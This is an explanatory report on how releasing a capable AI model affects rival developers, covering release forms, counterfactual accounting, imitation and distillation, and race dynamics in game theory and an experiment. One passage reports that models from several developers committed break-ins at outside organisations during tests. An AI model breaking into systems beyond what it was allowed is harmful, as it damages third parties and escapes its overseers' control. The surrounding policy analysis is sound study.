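# How releasing a capable AI model affects other developers, and how expectations and liability shape the decision

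## What a release is, and what counts as a second-order effect

A trained AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine what the model produces for any given input. Once training ends, the developer has to decide who else may use the model and on what terms. Releasing a model means letting people other than the developer use it, whether a few vetted partners or anyone who wants to download it.

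The usual safety question about a release is what users could do with the model and whom that would help or hurt. A release also affects the behaviour of people who never use the model. A rival may rush out its own product, or a smaller company may see that a technique works and copy it. Regulators and investors draw conclusions about what this developer, and developers generally, will publish next. A second-order effect is a consequence that comes about through what other people do in response to a release or in expectation of one.

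### Forms of release, and what the developer can undo

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses seven. How much the developer can take back later matters most for working out the consequences, and a shorter list is enough to capture that.

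| Form | What outsiders get | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing, or at most an announcement | Change, shelve or delete the model |
| Restricted release | Access for selected users, whom the developer has vetted or put under contract | Cut off any user; withdraw the model, if it runs on the developer's own servers |
| Public hosted access | Anyone can use the model through an app or a paid interface for software (an API), but the weights stay with the developer | Block users, add filters, fix faults for everyone at once, shut the model down |
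| Open weights | Anyone can download the model, run it and modify it | Publish a better version and ask websites to remove the old one; existing copies stay as they are |
| Fully open | The weights, plus the training code and data | The same as for open weights |

Staged release has no row of its own because it is a schedule. The developer publishes smaller or weaker versions of a model first and the full one later, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019.

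The largest difference in the table is between hosted access and open weights. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, describes it as a difference in control. The developer can update safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the model down while it runs on the developer's servers, but can do none of these once the weights are released.

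A developer that hosts its own model can withdraw it after release, as Anthropic did in June 2026. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for every user. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls. Such an order could not have removed an open-weight model from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Even for a hosted model, though, withdrawal only stops new use. Customers still had the answers and code they had already collected, and competitors presumably still had anything they had learned from watching the models at work.

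Open weights leave the developer with very little. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, gives the example of Mixtral 8x7B, a model that the French company Mistral distributed over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Hosting sites can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but anyone who kept a copy can share it again. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed its first open-weight model since GPT-2 to allow more safety testing. "This one can't be deprecated," wrote its head of research, Aidan Clark, whom The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) quoted. (To deprecate a model is to retire it from service.)

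A release can be irreversible even if many people cannot use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) separates release from access, since a model file is of little use to someone who cannot run it. The paper estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta, requires at least eight high-end processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. So when a developer publishes a very large model, companies and well-funded laboratories, including the developer's rivals, can run it immediately, while most other people use it through a hosting service.

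Anthropic chose a restricted release for Claude Mythos Preview because of cybersecurity concerns. This form of release keeps most of the control of a hosted model as long as the developer does the hosting. Restricted releases do leak, though. Solaiman points out that users can share screens or passwords, and that a vetted recipient of the weights can send them to others. Before publishing the weights of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, Stability AI gave people access to a hosted version. The weights leaked 12 days later.

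Restricting the most capable models to internal use has become a realistic option. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to a company statement quoted in Beaumont's (2026) *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. In November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. An unreleased model can still affect people outside the company. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists break-ins at outside organisations that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta committed during tests. Such harm comes from building and testing a model, and much of it would happen whether or not the developer released the model. That portion does not affect a comparison between releasing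 a model and keeping it internal.

### Direct effects, and the routes by which others respond

The direct effects of a release are what users do with the model, such as writing software or committing fraud. Second-order effects happen because someone else reacts to the release. The two can overlap, as when a rival developer pays for access and trains its own model on the answers (distillation). The rival is a user, but the good or harm its new model does depends on the rival's own decision to build and publish it, so that good or harm should count only as a second-order effect.

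A release prompts reactions from other people in three main ways, the most familiar of which is by putting pressure on other developers. It shows what is possible, gives imitators something to work from and draws customers away from slower companies. Solaiman and colleagues describe competitive pressure to deploy faster, widen access and reduce friction for users. They also describe how the Chinese company DeepSeek shifted expectations with R1, a cheap and capable open-weight model released in January 2025, and how other developers released notable models within weeks.

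Expected willingness to release is other people's estimate of how likely a developer is to release a given kind of model, and how soon. It can affect decisions before any release takes place: a company that expects a competitor's model in March has a reason to ship in February. The estimate can also fall. In November 2026, Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), a Brazilian article drawing on reporting by the news site Axios, described a debate among staff at OpenAI and Anthropic over whether to keep future frontier models inside the laboratories. Neither company had adopted this as a general policy, but a rival reading the news might have revised its guess about what it would soon have to compete with.

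Legal and reputational exposure first affects the developer, which may have to pay for harm or take the blame for it. Bengio and colleagues note that reputational, legal and commercial constraints now give AI companies a reason to deploy safely, and that thieves who stole a model would face none of them. The exposure has a second-order effect when other companies learn from it, as when a lawsuit over one company's release gives the others an idea of what a similar release might cost. That cost is harder to judge for open weights because, as Bengio and colleagues also note, it is unclear who should be held responsible for harm when somebody else has modified the model.

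### An accounting rule

To compare these effects with the direct ones, it helps to put them into a single sum:

**Total effect = direct effect + the sum, over other developers, of (change in the probability that the developer acts × effect of that act)**

In symbols, T = D + Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × Eᵢ. Here D is the direct effect, pᵢ is the probability that developer i acts if the release goes ahead, qᵢ is the probability that it acts without the release, and Eᵢ is the effect of that action. The sum uses pᵢ − qᵢ because it is meant to capture the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it.

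In an invented example, a release does 2 units of direct harm. Without it, each of three rivals has a 0.5 chance of releasing a model that does 4 units of harm, and the release raises that chance to 0.7. The expected indirect harm is then 3 × 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 units, which is more than the direct harm, and the total is 4.4 units.

Counting only the harm from users gives 2 units and leaves out indirect harm. Attributing everything rivals do afterwards to the release gives 3 × 0.7 × 4 = 8.4 units of indirect harm, but on average 6 of those (3 × 0.5 × 4) would have happened anyway. The result also depends on how much the release raises each rival's chance. With these numbers, a rise of about 0.17 makes indirect harm equal to direct harm, while a rise of 0.05 produces only 0.6 units of indirect harm.

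The "act" in this rule must have a deadline, such as "releases within a year". Without one, the rule would miss the effect on a rival that was always going to publish but now does so six months sooner, because the probability that it ever publishes has not changed.

The direct term also needs a counterfactual. Policy writers use the term marginal risk for the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In the example, if the rivals decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases anyway is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. If any rival's model would serve the same criminals equally well, seven-eighths of the harm that users do with this model would probably have happened without it. The 2 units in the example must therefore include only the harm that remains after subtracting that share. Similarly, three similar rival models are unlikely to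 do three times the harm of one, so counting 4 units for each may be too much.

Benefits go into the same sum with the opposite sign, and the sum can include anyone who reacts to the release, not just developers. Bengio and colleagues note that open weights let more researchers study a model and test it for flaws. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, add that open models may contribute to new defences. Suppose the release in the example also gives each of four security teams a 0.5 chance, up from 0.3, of building a tool that prevents 3 units of harm. This subtracts 4 × 0.2 × 3 = 2.4 units from the sum, which exactly cancels the rivals' contribution.

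Holding a model back also has second-order effects. If a developer's decision to do so lowers each rival's chance of releasing from 0.5 to 0.4, it avoids 3 × 0.1 × 4 = 1.2 units of expected harm, in addition to the direct harm. If the rivals instead rush to serve the customers it left waiting, the second-order effect is to increase harm.

### Why the counterfactual term is hard to estimate

Developers can get some evidence on the direct term before they release a model. Zhang describes how OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. On questions about practical know-how for biological work, the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and other leading open-weight models did about as well. Such comparisons give a rough baseline, but they are less common than they should be. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management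 Framework* (2026), most current evaluations still do not compare models systematically with what is already available.

The choice of baseline is open to dispute. Kapoor and colleagues argue that one can compare an open release with the status quo or with a more restricted release of the same model, and that the second comparison depends on how well the restricted version's safeguards work. If users can easily get round an interface's filters, restricting the model to that interface adds little safety. The comparison should also account for defences, which people will strengthen as the risk grows. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists how much counterfactual risk open-weight models pose, relative to closed ones, as an unresolved uncertainty.

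No test can measure how much a release changes a rival's probability of acting, because companies keep their release plans private and we can't observe what would have happened without the release. Solaiman and colleagues mention Mistral Small 3 among the models that followed DeepSeek's R1. It appeared within weeks, so it was almost certainly well under way before R1 came out, and R1 may have changed its release date or terms, or nothing at all. Finding out would require knowing what Mistral was planning beforehand. NTIA describes a related difficulty with evidence on risk. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so the evidence that might justify holding a model back may arrive only after its release.

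The rule can also miss harm that developers cause together. If two developers are each certain to publish the same dangerous model, the rule gives each of them a counterfactual effect of zero because the other would publish anyway, even though together they cause all the harm. NTIA uses marginal risk as its standard, but warns against concluding that an unsafe open model is fine to distribute as long as equally unsafe systems exist.

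Risk can also build up over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 0.3 units of risk, an amount that may look tolerable, add 3 units in total. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. It proposes that companies or regulators set a stable limit for tolerable risk before measuring how much each release adds, though it acknowledges that better defences could keep the added risk low even as models improve.

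## How a release helps other developers build a similar model

To match a rival's model, a developer has to know that such a model can be built. It also needs a method, training data, computing power (compute) and people who can manage a very large training run. A release supplies some of these. At the least, it shows that such a model exists and is useful. Many releases also come with a paper on how the model was built. Anyone who can use the model can collect its answers and train on them, and anyone with the weights has the model itself.

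### Proof that it can be done

OpenAI described its language model GPT-3 in a paper in May 2020, and other companies spent the next two years building models like it. Ben Cottier traced the origins of nine large language models, including GPT-3, in Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He did the research mostly in 2022, using public sources and interviews or emails with about 30 experts. Seven of the nine models resembled GPT-3 in design and were similarly capable or better.

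DeepMind had a better model than GPT-3, called Gopher, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but published nothing about it for another year. Outside researchers couldn't get the weights of a model about as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after the paper, when Meta released OPT-175B to researchers it approved. OPT-175B was also the first successful deliberate copy of GPT-3.

Cottier concludes that compute was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. He estimates that compute for GPT-3 cost $49 million, including trial and error, and that compute for OPT-175B cost $6 million two years later, when chips were more efficient and more know-how was public. For a typical project of this kind, he estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as labour. The next obstacle was a shortage of skilled people, which money could partly make up for. A team of four with two years' experience between them could probably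 have replicated GPT-3 with about $10 million for compute. With only $2 million, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to do it.

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that helped imitators, ahead of sponsored compute and open-source training tools. Publicity mattered for Google and DeepMind because they already had the engineers, data and compute but, on his account, had not realised how useful such models were or how predictably they improved with size. Compute was the obstacle for others, such as university researchers, who could learn the same lesson from the GPT-3 paper but could not pay for the training.

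This ranking depends on what people inside those companies believed before and after May 2020, which outsiders can only infer. Cottier warns that many of his conclusions rest on argument and intuition, and that he generalises from a few cases in one field. He guesses that if OpenAI had not published the GPT-3 paper and its earlier work on scaling, another developer would have made an equivalent discovery about six months later. His 90% range is 1 to 18 months, so the publication could have been either a minor matter or a very important one.

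A developer can provide this proof without releasing the model, because a paper with believable results is enough. Some of the influence that people attribute to a release therefore comes from the announcement. A developer that keeps a model internal but publicises its scores still shows well-equipped rivals that the investment is worth making.

### Published methods and settings

A paper can also describe the model's architecture, training process and hyperparameters (settings that developers choose before training starts, such as the learning rate). The developers in all of Cottier's case studies published these details. He estimates that knowing every hyperparameter saves an imitator about 8% of the compute needed to replicate a model like GPT-3, with a range of 1% to 20%.

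EleutherAI, a research collective that began with volunteers, reused GPT-3's settings for its own model, GPT-NeoX-20B, and Cottier thinks this saved about a month. He also thinks the project lost about two months because nobody had published suitable training code, and another four weeks because large datasets and the code to prepare them were hard to get. Meta, which had more staff and money, lost only about two weeks for lack of code.

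An insight that makes training more efficient can help an imitator much more than a list of settings. In 2022 DeepMind published the scaling rules behind its Chinchilla model, which showed how to balance a model's size against the amount of text it learns from. Cottier estimates that following them cuts the compute needed for a given performance to about a third. The imitator still has to pay for that compute and find people who can use it well. EleutherAI had the settings for GPT-3 and plenty of enthusiasm, but Cottier judged that its attempt to replicate the model had still not succeeded when he wrote.

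Developers can slow imitators by publishing later. Cottier estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, both times partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. He believes both delays slowed imitators significantly but does not estimate by how much.

### Copying from a model's answers

Distillation requires access to a working model, so it depends on a release more directly than the first two channels do. An imitator can train its model on a stronger model's answers. It can also have the stronger model grade its own model's attempts, then train on those grades. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. An imitator still needs engineers, training compute, and a reasonably good model to start from. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that large-scale distillation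 also requires advanced chips.

That post accused three Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to distill Anthropic's Claude models. Earlier in February, OpenAI had made a similar allegation about DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee (Liu, 2026, *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*). Later, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators (The Standard, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*), and OpenAI accused Moonshot (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI?* gives the figures for the Moonshot complaint.

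| Accuser, 2026 | Accused | Claimed traffic | Claimed accounts or users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 23 February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 accounts for DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together |
| Anthropic, 23 February | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Included in the 24,000 |
| Anthropic, 23 February | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Included in the 24,000 |
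| Anthropic, 10 June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges | Almost 25,000 accounts |
| OpenAI, September | Moonshot | Up to 16,000 requests on 24 and 25 July | Over 15,000 users |

Alibaba had no comment, Eastland reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of 'illicitly' accessing Claude AI model*. DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations when Liu wrote. Moonshot denied that its open-weight model Kimi K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, attributed K3's performance to the company's own architecture, 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. But Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model Fable to build K3, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*.

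China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims about distillation on 9 September, after US agencies issued an advisory on the subject. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that a spokesperson called the claims groundless and said distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate, but objects to the false accounts, the breach of its terms and the use of its model to build a competitor.

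Outsiders cannot check most of this, because the evidence is in the accusers' logs. Anthropic says it matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and traced other accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. OpenAI was unsure whether all the users it had found belonged to one group, though it believed that a core of them had ties to Moonshot. Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, since it cites the campaigns as a reason for the chip export controls it has long supported.

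Even if every number in the table is right, the table measures how hard someone tried to copy a model, not how much ability they gained. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, so the traffic that OpenAI counted on 24 and 25 July came too late to have shaped the model as launched. Anthropic's suspension of Fable ended only on 1 July, so Moonshot had about two weeks to collect data from it before the launch, plus whatever it had collected before the suspension. Some evidence suggests that K3 did learn from Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, as The Insider reports, though a model might also pick up that habit from Claude's answers on public websites. Dean Ball, who heads work on strategic futures at OpenAI and has criticised K3 for other reasons, conceded that distillation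 could not account for its performance, according to 李. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) cites researchers who made a similar point about the lack of evidence. Distillation probably helps a competent developer catch up on particular skills, such as coding, but nobody has published a good estimate of how many months it saves.

The MiniMax case gives a rare view of an imitator reacting to a release. Anthropic says it was already watching the campaign when it launched a new Claude model, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If this account is right, the release quickly changed what a competitor was training on, even though Anthropic does not sell Claude in that competitor's country. The accused companies bought access through resellers. A developer that offers a model to the general public should probably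 assume that determined competitors will get access too.

### The weights themselves

Someone who has the weights can skip the training run, which is the most expensive step. Cottier estimated that BLOOM, an open-weight model similar to GPT-3, could produce 150 million words a day for about $240, while the same amount of text from OpenAI's paid interface cost about $4,000. Even the largest deployment he thought viable would have cost about a fifth as much as developing the model, with a range of 10% to 68%. Hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and skill to run such a model, but he was 85% confident that the only publicly known developers of such models were companies that did machine-learning research and had more than $10 million, sometimes working with universities or state bodies.

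The weights also give an imitator something to train further, which costs far less than starting from nothing. But they don't come with the original training data, the code or the staff who built the model, so a company that wants to build a better model from scratch still has to pay most of what it would have paid without the release. Cottier thinks that what developers published about GPT-3-like models made little difference to OpenAI, Google or DeepMind, apart from the basic insight about usefulness and scale.

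Different developers benefit from different parts of a release. A leading laboratory may need only to learn that something works, which a single paper can show. Weights are most valuable to groups that could never have trained the model themselves. Those groups may have little effect on the race between the leading developers but a large effect on how many people can use or misuse the technology.

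### How long imitation takes now

The delays of 7 and 23 months come from older cases. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests, which is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months.

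Imitation used to be slower. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* notes that Meta's Llama 3 405B took more than a year to reproduce the capability of GPT-4. The first really capable open reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1, arrived four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. (A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers.)

The four-month figure is an average and may understate how far open models lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, so private tests are a useful check. *How far behind are open models* found that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. If that still applied, the four-month lag would be nearly eight months. The same analysis notes that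 tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a poor hosting service can make a model look worse than it is.

An imitator can quickly match an earlier model and still be well behind the current best one. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that in June the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on an index, matching a score GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

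These lags don't measure the effect of a release. As with Mistral Small 3 after R1, a model that appears a few months after a rival's may be a copy, or its developer may already have been training something similar.

Parallel work is probably the main reason the leading developers release similar models so close together. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex both came out on 5 February 2026, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro followed two weeks later. The three scored within 1.4 points of one another on Epoch AI's index, well inside the margin of error. None of these companies could have built its model by copying a release that was at most two weeks old, although all of them had been learning from one another's earlier models for years.

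### The argument that others will build it anyway

If imitation is this quick, a developer may wonder whether holding a model back achieves anything. EleutherAI gave an early and forceful version of this argument when it was building an open model on the scale of GPT-3. In *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI reasons roughly as follows:

1. The GPT-3 paper had already shown that building such a model is simple in principle. More than 99% of the damage from GPT-3's release happened when OpenAI published it.
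2. These models keep improving as developers spend more on training, so anyone with enough money can buy the capability.
3. Well-funded organisations were already buying it. EleutherAI lists six models, including HyperCLOVA and Wudao 2.0, and cites an OpenAI estimate of a lead of about six months at best.
4. The most dangerous 1% of actors will probably do more than 99% of the harm, and nobody can keep the technology out of their hands.
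5. Withholding the model therefore does little to stop dangerous people, while it does stop researchers who could have studied the model and prepared defences.

The claim about the paper agrees with what Cottier found about publicity, although EleutherAI gives no calculation for the 99%. But "others will build it" doesn't imply "withholding achieves little", because others may build it much later. EleutherAI wrote that if volunteers with donated compute could build such a model, just about anyone could. But its own GPT-NeoX-20B had 20 billion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. Cottier was 85% confident that, two years after the GPT-3 paper, no university, very small company or independent group had publicly built a comparable model alone. The six-month lead applied to rich companies. Everyone else had to wait for somebody to release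 the weights, so a release in 2020 would have given them access nearly two years earlier.

The claim about dangerous actors has a similar weakness. It holds if the most dangerous people belong to governments or large companies that can train their own models. But a criminal group that can spend $240 a day and could never raise $6 million gets the capability only if someone releases a model that has it. EleutherAI needs a reason to think such groups do little of the harm, and its post does not give one.

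If Cottier is right, Google and DeepMind built their models after concluding from GPT-3 that it was worth doing. In that case, OpenAI could not have defended publishing GPT-3 by saying that Google and DeepMind were going to build one anyway, since its own publication was part of the reason they did. EleutherAI came later and could more plausibly say that its choice made little difference. But each developer that follows this reasoning adds another model for the next one to cite, and the prediction that somebody will release becomes more accurate because people act on it.

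So the argument is strongest when independent developers are already close to finishing similar models, as the leading companies were in February 2026. It is weakest for a developer that is well ahead, or for one about to publish weights when its rivals offer only hosted access.

EleutherAI also argued that research access was worth the months lost. Some safety research requires the weights, especially interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. Some abilities appear only in large models, which few academics can afford to train. GPT-3 had also been in use for a while without catastrophe, which EleutherAI took as good evidence that models of that size were not "world-endingly dangerous". It wanted the research done before models became truly dangerous.

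Research access is a serious reason to release a model, even if withholding it would do some good. A person can accept that a release gives some bad actors a model a year early and still think the research is worth it. But if another developer is about to publish the weights of an equivalent model, researchers will soon have those weights anyway, and the release adds only a few months of study. The claims that withholding is useless and that researchers need the release can therefore both hold only when other developers build similar models and keep them closed. That was the situation when EleutherAI wrote. Cottier identified nine GPT-3-like models that developers had built before OPT-175B, and none of them had widely accessible weights. In 2026, capable open-weight models appear every few months, so one more adds less for most researchers unless it is clearly better than the rest.

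EleutherAI did not extend its argument to models of unprecedented size. It wrote that it would not release a model with, say, a quadrillion parameters, because no one could know what such a system might do. Its evidence of safety came from a model that people had already been using, and a developer releasing the first model of its kind has no such evidence.

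## How one developer's release brings forward another's

Copying matters little to a company that has a similar model nearly ready, but a rival's release may still change when it releases its own. It can release sooner than planned by, for example, cutting short its safety testing, in which staff and outside experts look for dangerous abilities and ways around the safeguards. Worries about an AI "race" are largely about companies trading testing for speed. A small game with made-up numbers shows when a company would make this trade, and when a rival's release would be the reason.

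### A game with two developers

Two developers, A and B, have each trained a similar model. Each can release its model now, untested, or test it first and release it later. If one releases before the other, the first earns 10 and the second earns 3. If both make the same choice, each earns 8. Releasing untested also costs a developer c, its own expected losses (such as repairs, lost customers and lawsuits) from faults that testing would have caught.

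| | B tests first | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | A gets 8, B gets 8 | A gets 3, B gets 10 − c |
| **A releases now** | A gets 10 − c, B gets 3 | A gets 8 − c, B gets 8 − c |

If B tests, A earns 8 by testing and 10 − c by releasing, so A prefers to release when c is below 2. If B releases, A earns 3 by testing and 8 − c by releasing, so A prefers to release when c is below 5. B faces the same comparisons.

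When c is below 2, each developer does better by releasing, whatever the other does. With c = 1, both release and earn 7 each, although each would earn 8 if both tested. Neither gains by testing alone, because a developer that tests while its rival releases earns only 3. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

When c is above 5, both developers test. For example, if c = 6, a developer whose rival has released earns 3 by testing and 2 by rushing its own release.

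When c is between 2 and 5, each developer wants to do what the other does. With c = 3, if both are testing, a developer that switches to releasing gets 7 instead of 8. If both are releasing, a developer that switches to testing gets 3 instead of 5. Either situation is stable once both developers expect it. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them keep to the plan.

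In the middle range, A's choice depends on what it expects B to do. Let r be A's estimate of the probability that B will release now. Testing earns A an average of 8 − 5r, and releasing earns it 10 − c − 2r, so testing is better when r is below (c − 2)/3. That threshold is one-third when c = 3 and two-thirds when c = 4.

So far both developers have chosen without seeing the other's choice. Suppose instead that B has already released and that A can still tie by releasing at once. A now gets 3 if it tests and 8 − c if it releases. With c = 3, A would have tested if B had tested, but now it releases, so B's release has brought A's forward. Under the accounting rule for second-order effects, B's release has raised the probability that A releases untested from 0 to 1. With c = 1 A would have released anyway, and with c = 6 it still tests, so B's release doesn't change A's choice.

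For rushing to help, A must also be close enough to come first by skipping its tests. If it would come second anyway, it would earn 3 − c by rushing and 3 by taking its time.

A developer has less reason to release first if it expects a rival to follow quickly. In the middle range, if B knows that A would follow immediately, B can expect 8 − c from releasing and 8 from testing, so it tests. Problems arise in this range when developers decide in private and have to guess each other's plans.

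### What makes testing more likely

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, analysed the same problem using variables instead of specific numbers. In their game, a company "cooperates" if it maintains an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and assessing its systems' effects on society, and "defects" if it does not. They identify five factors that make cooperation more likely, each corresponding to part of the game above.

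| Factor | What it means in the game |
|---|---|
| High trust | Each developer thinks the other will probably test (r is low) |
| Shared upside | Both earn more than 8 when both test |
| Low exposure | A developer that tests while its rival releases earns more than 3 |
| Low advantage | A developer that releases while its rival tests earns less than 10 − c |
| Shared downside | Both earn less than 8 − c when both release untested |

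Askell and colleagues describe legal liability as raising c, which changes the last two payoffs together. They think this also explains why drug companies do not usually cut safety to beat each other to market, even though they gain a great deal from being early. Regulators, courts and customers have already made unsafe drugs expensive for the companies that sell them.

Trust alone can lead both developers to test in a Stag Hunt, but not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. If B convinces A that it will test, A will test too when c = 3. When c = 1, A will still release, because doing so gives it the market to itself.

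Companies release models repeatedly, which encourages testing even when c is low. Suppose c = 1 and both developers have been testing. A can release without testing and earn 9 instead of 8 in that round. If B responds by releasing untested models from then on, A earns 7 instead of 8 in every later round. So A gains by skipping testing only if it expects, on average, less than one more round. Askell and colleagues point out that very fast progress could weaken this restraint, because a company that expects the next model to settle the contest has little reason to fear retaliation. The restraint also requires B to find out whether A tested, which may be hard from outside.

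### What the game leaves out

The most obvious omission is the number of developers. Suppose that c = 3, so that A tests only if it puts the chance of being beaten to market below one-third, and that each rival independently has a 20% chance of releasing now. With one rival, A tests. With two, the chance that at least one of them releases is 36%, and A releases. With five it is 67%. Each rival is as cautious as before, yet A has more reason to hurry. (This assumes that A loses as much when one rival out of several gets ahead as when its only rival does.)

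The game also assumes that testing only delays release. In practice, testers find faults that customers would have disliked, and a more reliable model may sell better. If testing adds an amount b to what the developer earns, the limits of 2 and 5 apply to c + b instead of c. A developer with c = 1 and b = 2 would be in the middle range, where trust can help. Askell and colleagues make a weaker assumption, which is only that safety spending speeds up development less than other spending would.

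Second place may also be worth more than 3, because a later entrant can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. Askell and colleagues cite others who argue that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and say their own paper analyzes more pessimistic cases. If second place were worth 6, A would release when c was below 2 and test when it was above 2, whatever B did. There would no longer be a middle range of c in which B's release brings A's forward.

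The table leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose each untested release does 20 units of harm to people who are neither customers nor owners of the company. With c = 1, both developers release, and together they lose 2 units compared with testing, while outsiders lose 40. An agreement to test would be worth very little to the companies and a lot to everyone else, so it would be unwise to count on the companies to arrange one. Pollution poses the same problem, and Askell and colleagues expect AI companies to spend too little on preventing such harms.

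Haste can be good for outsiders too. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which companies all want to avoid but which benefits customers. People who use an AI model for medical research or office work gain from having it a few months earlier. Whether a hurried release is bad overall depends on whether the extra harm outweighs that gain, which the game doesn't determine.

### An experiment with paired players

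The game assumes that companies calculate their interests correctly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some evidence on what people do in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that finds research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant.

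In each round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe move took a player one step forward, and an Unsafe move took them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately. Players got 1 unit each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending each round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

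Playing Unsafe risked a "setback", which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only winners and tied players could suffer one. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that had been Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Over the expected nine rounds, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn an average of about 61 each in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. In the two riskier groups, players could therefore do much better if both always chose Safe. But each had an incentive to choose Unsafe occasionally. Against an opponent who always chose Safe, one Unsafe move in nine was enough to win the whole prize, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% chance of a setback.

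From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the group facing a maximum risk of 10%, and about 56% in each of the others. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were no more careful than those facing 60%, and people who chose riskier gambles in a separate task were no more likely to play Unsafe.

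The results about rivals come from analyses the researchers decided on afterwards. In their simpler models, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just done so. In fuller models, which allowed for combinations of circumstances, this ratio was 1.8 to 1.9 among players whose own last move had been Safe. In the type of model the researchers had registered in advance, it was only about 1.3 and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

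The evidence that falling behind makes people take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a quarter lower for each step of lead in one full model (p = 0.048) and about a fifth lower in the other (p = 0.113). After a round in which a player had chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, however, that player was estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again if ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these are associations and do not isolate the effect of one move on the next.

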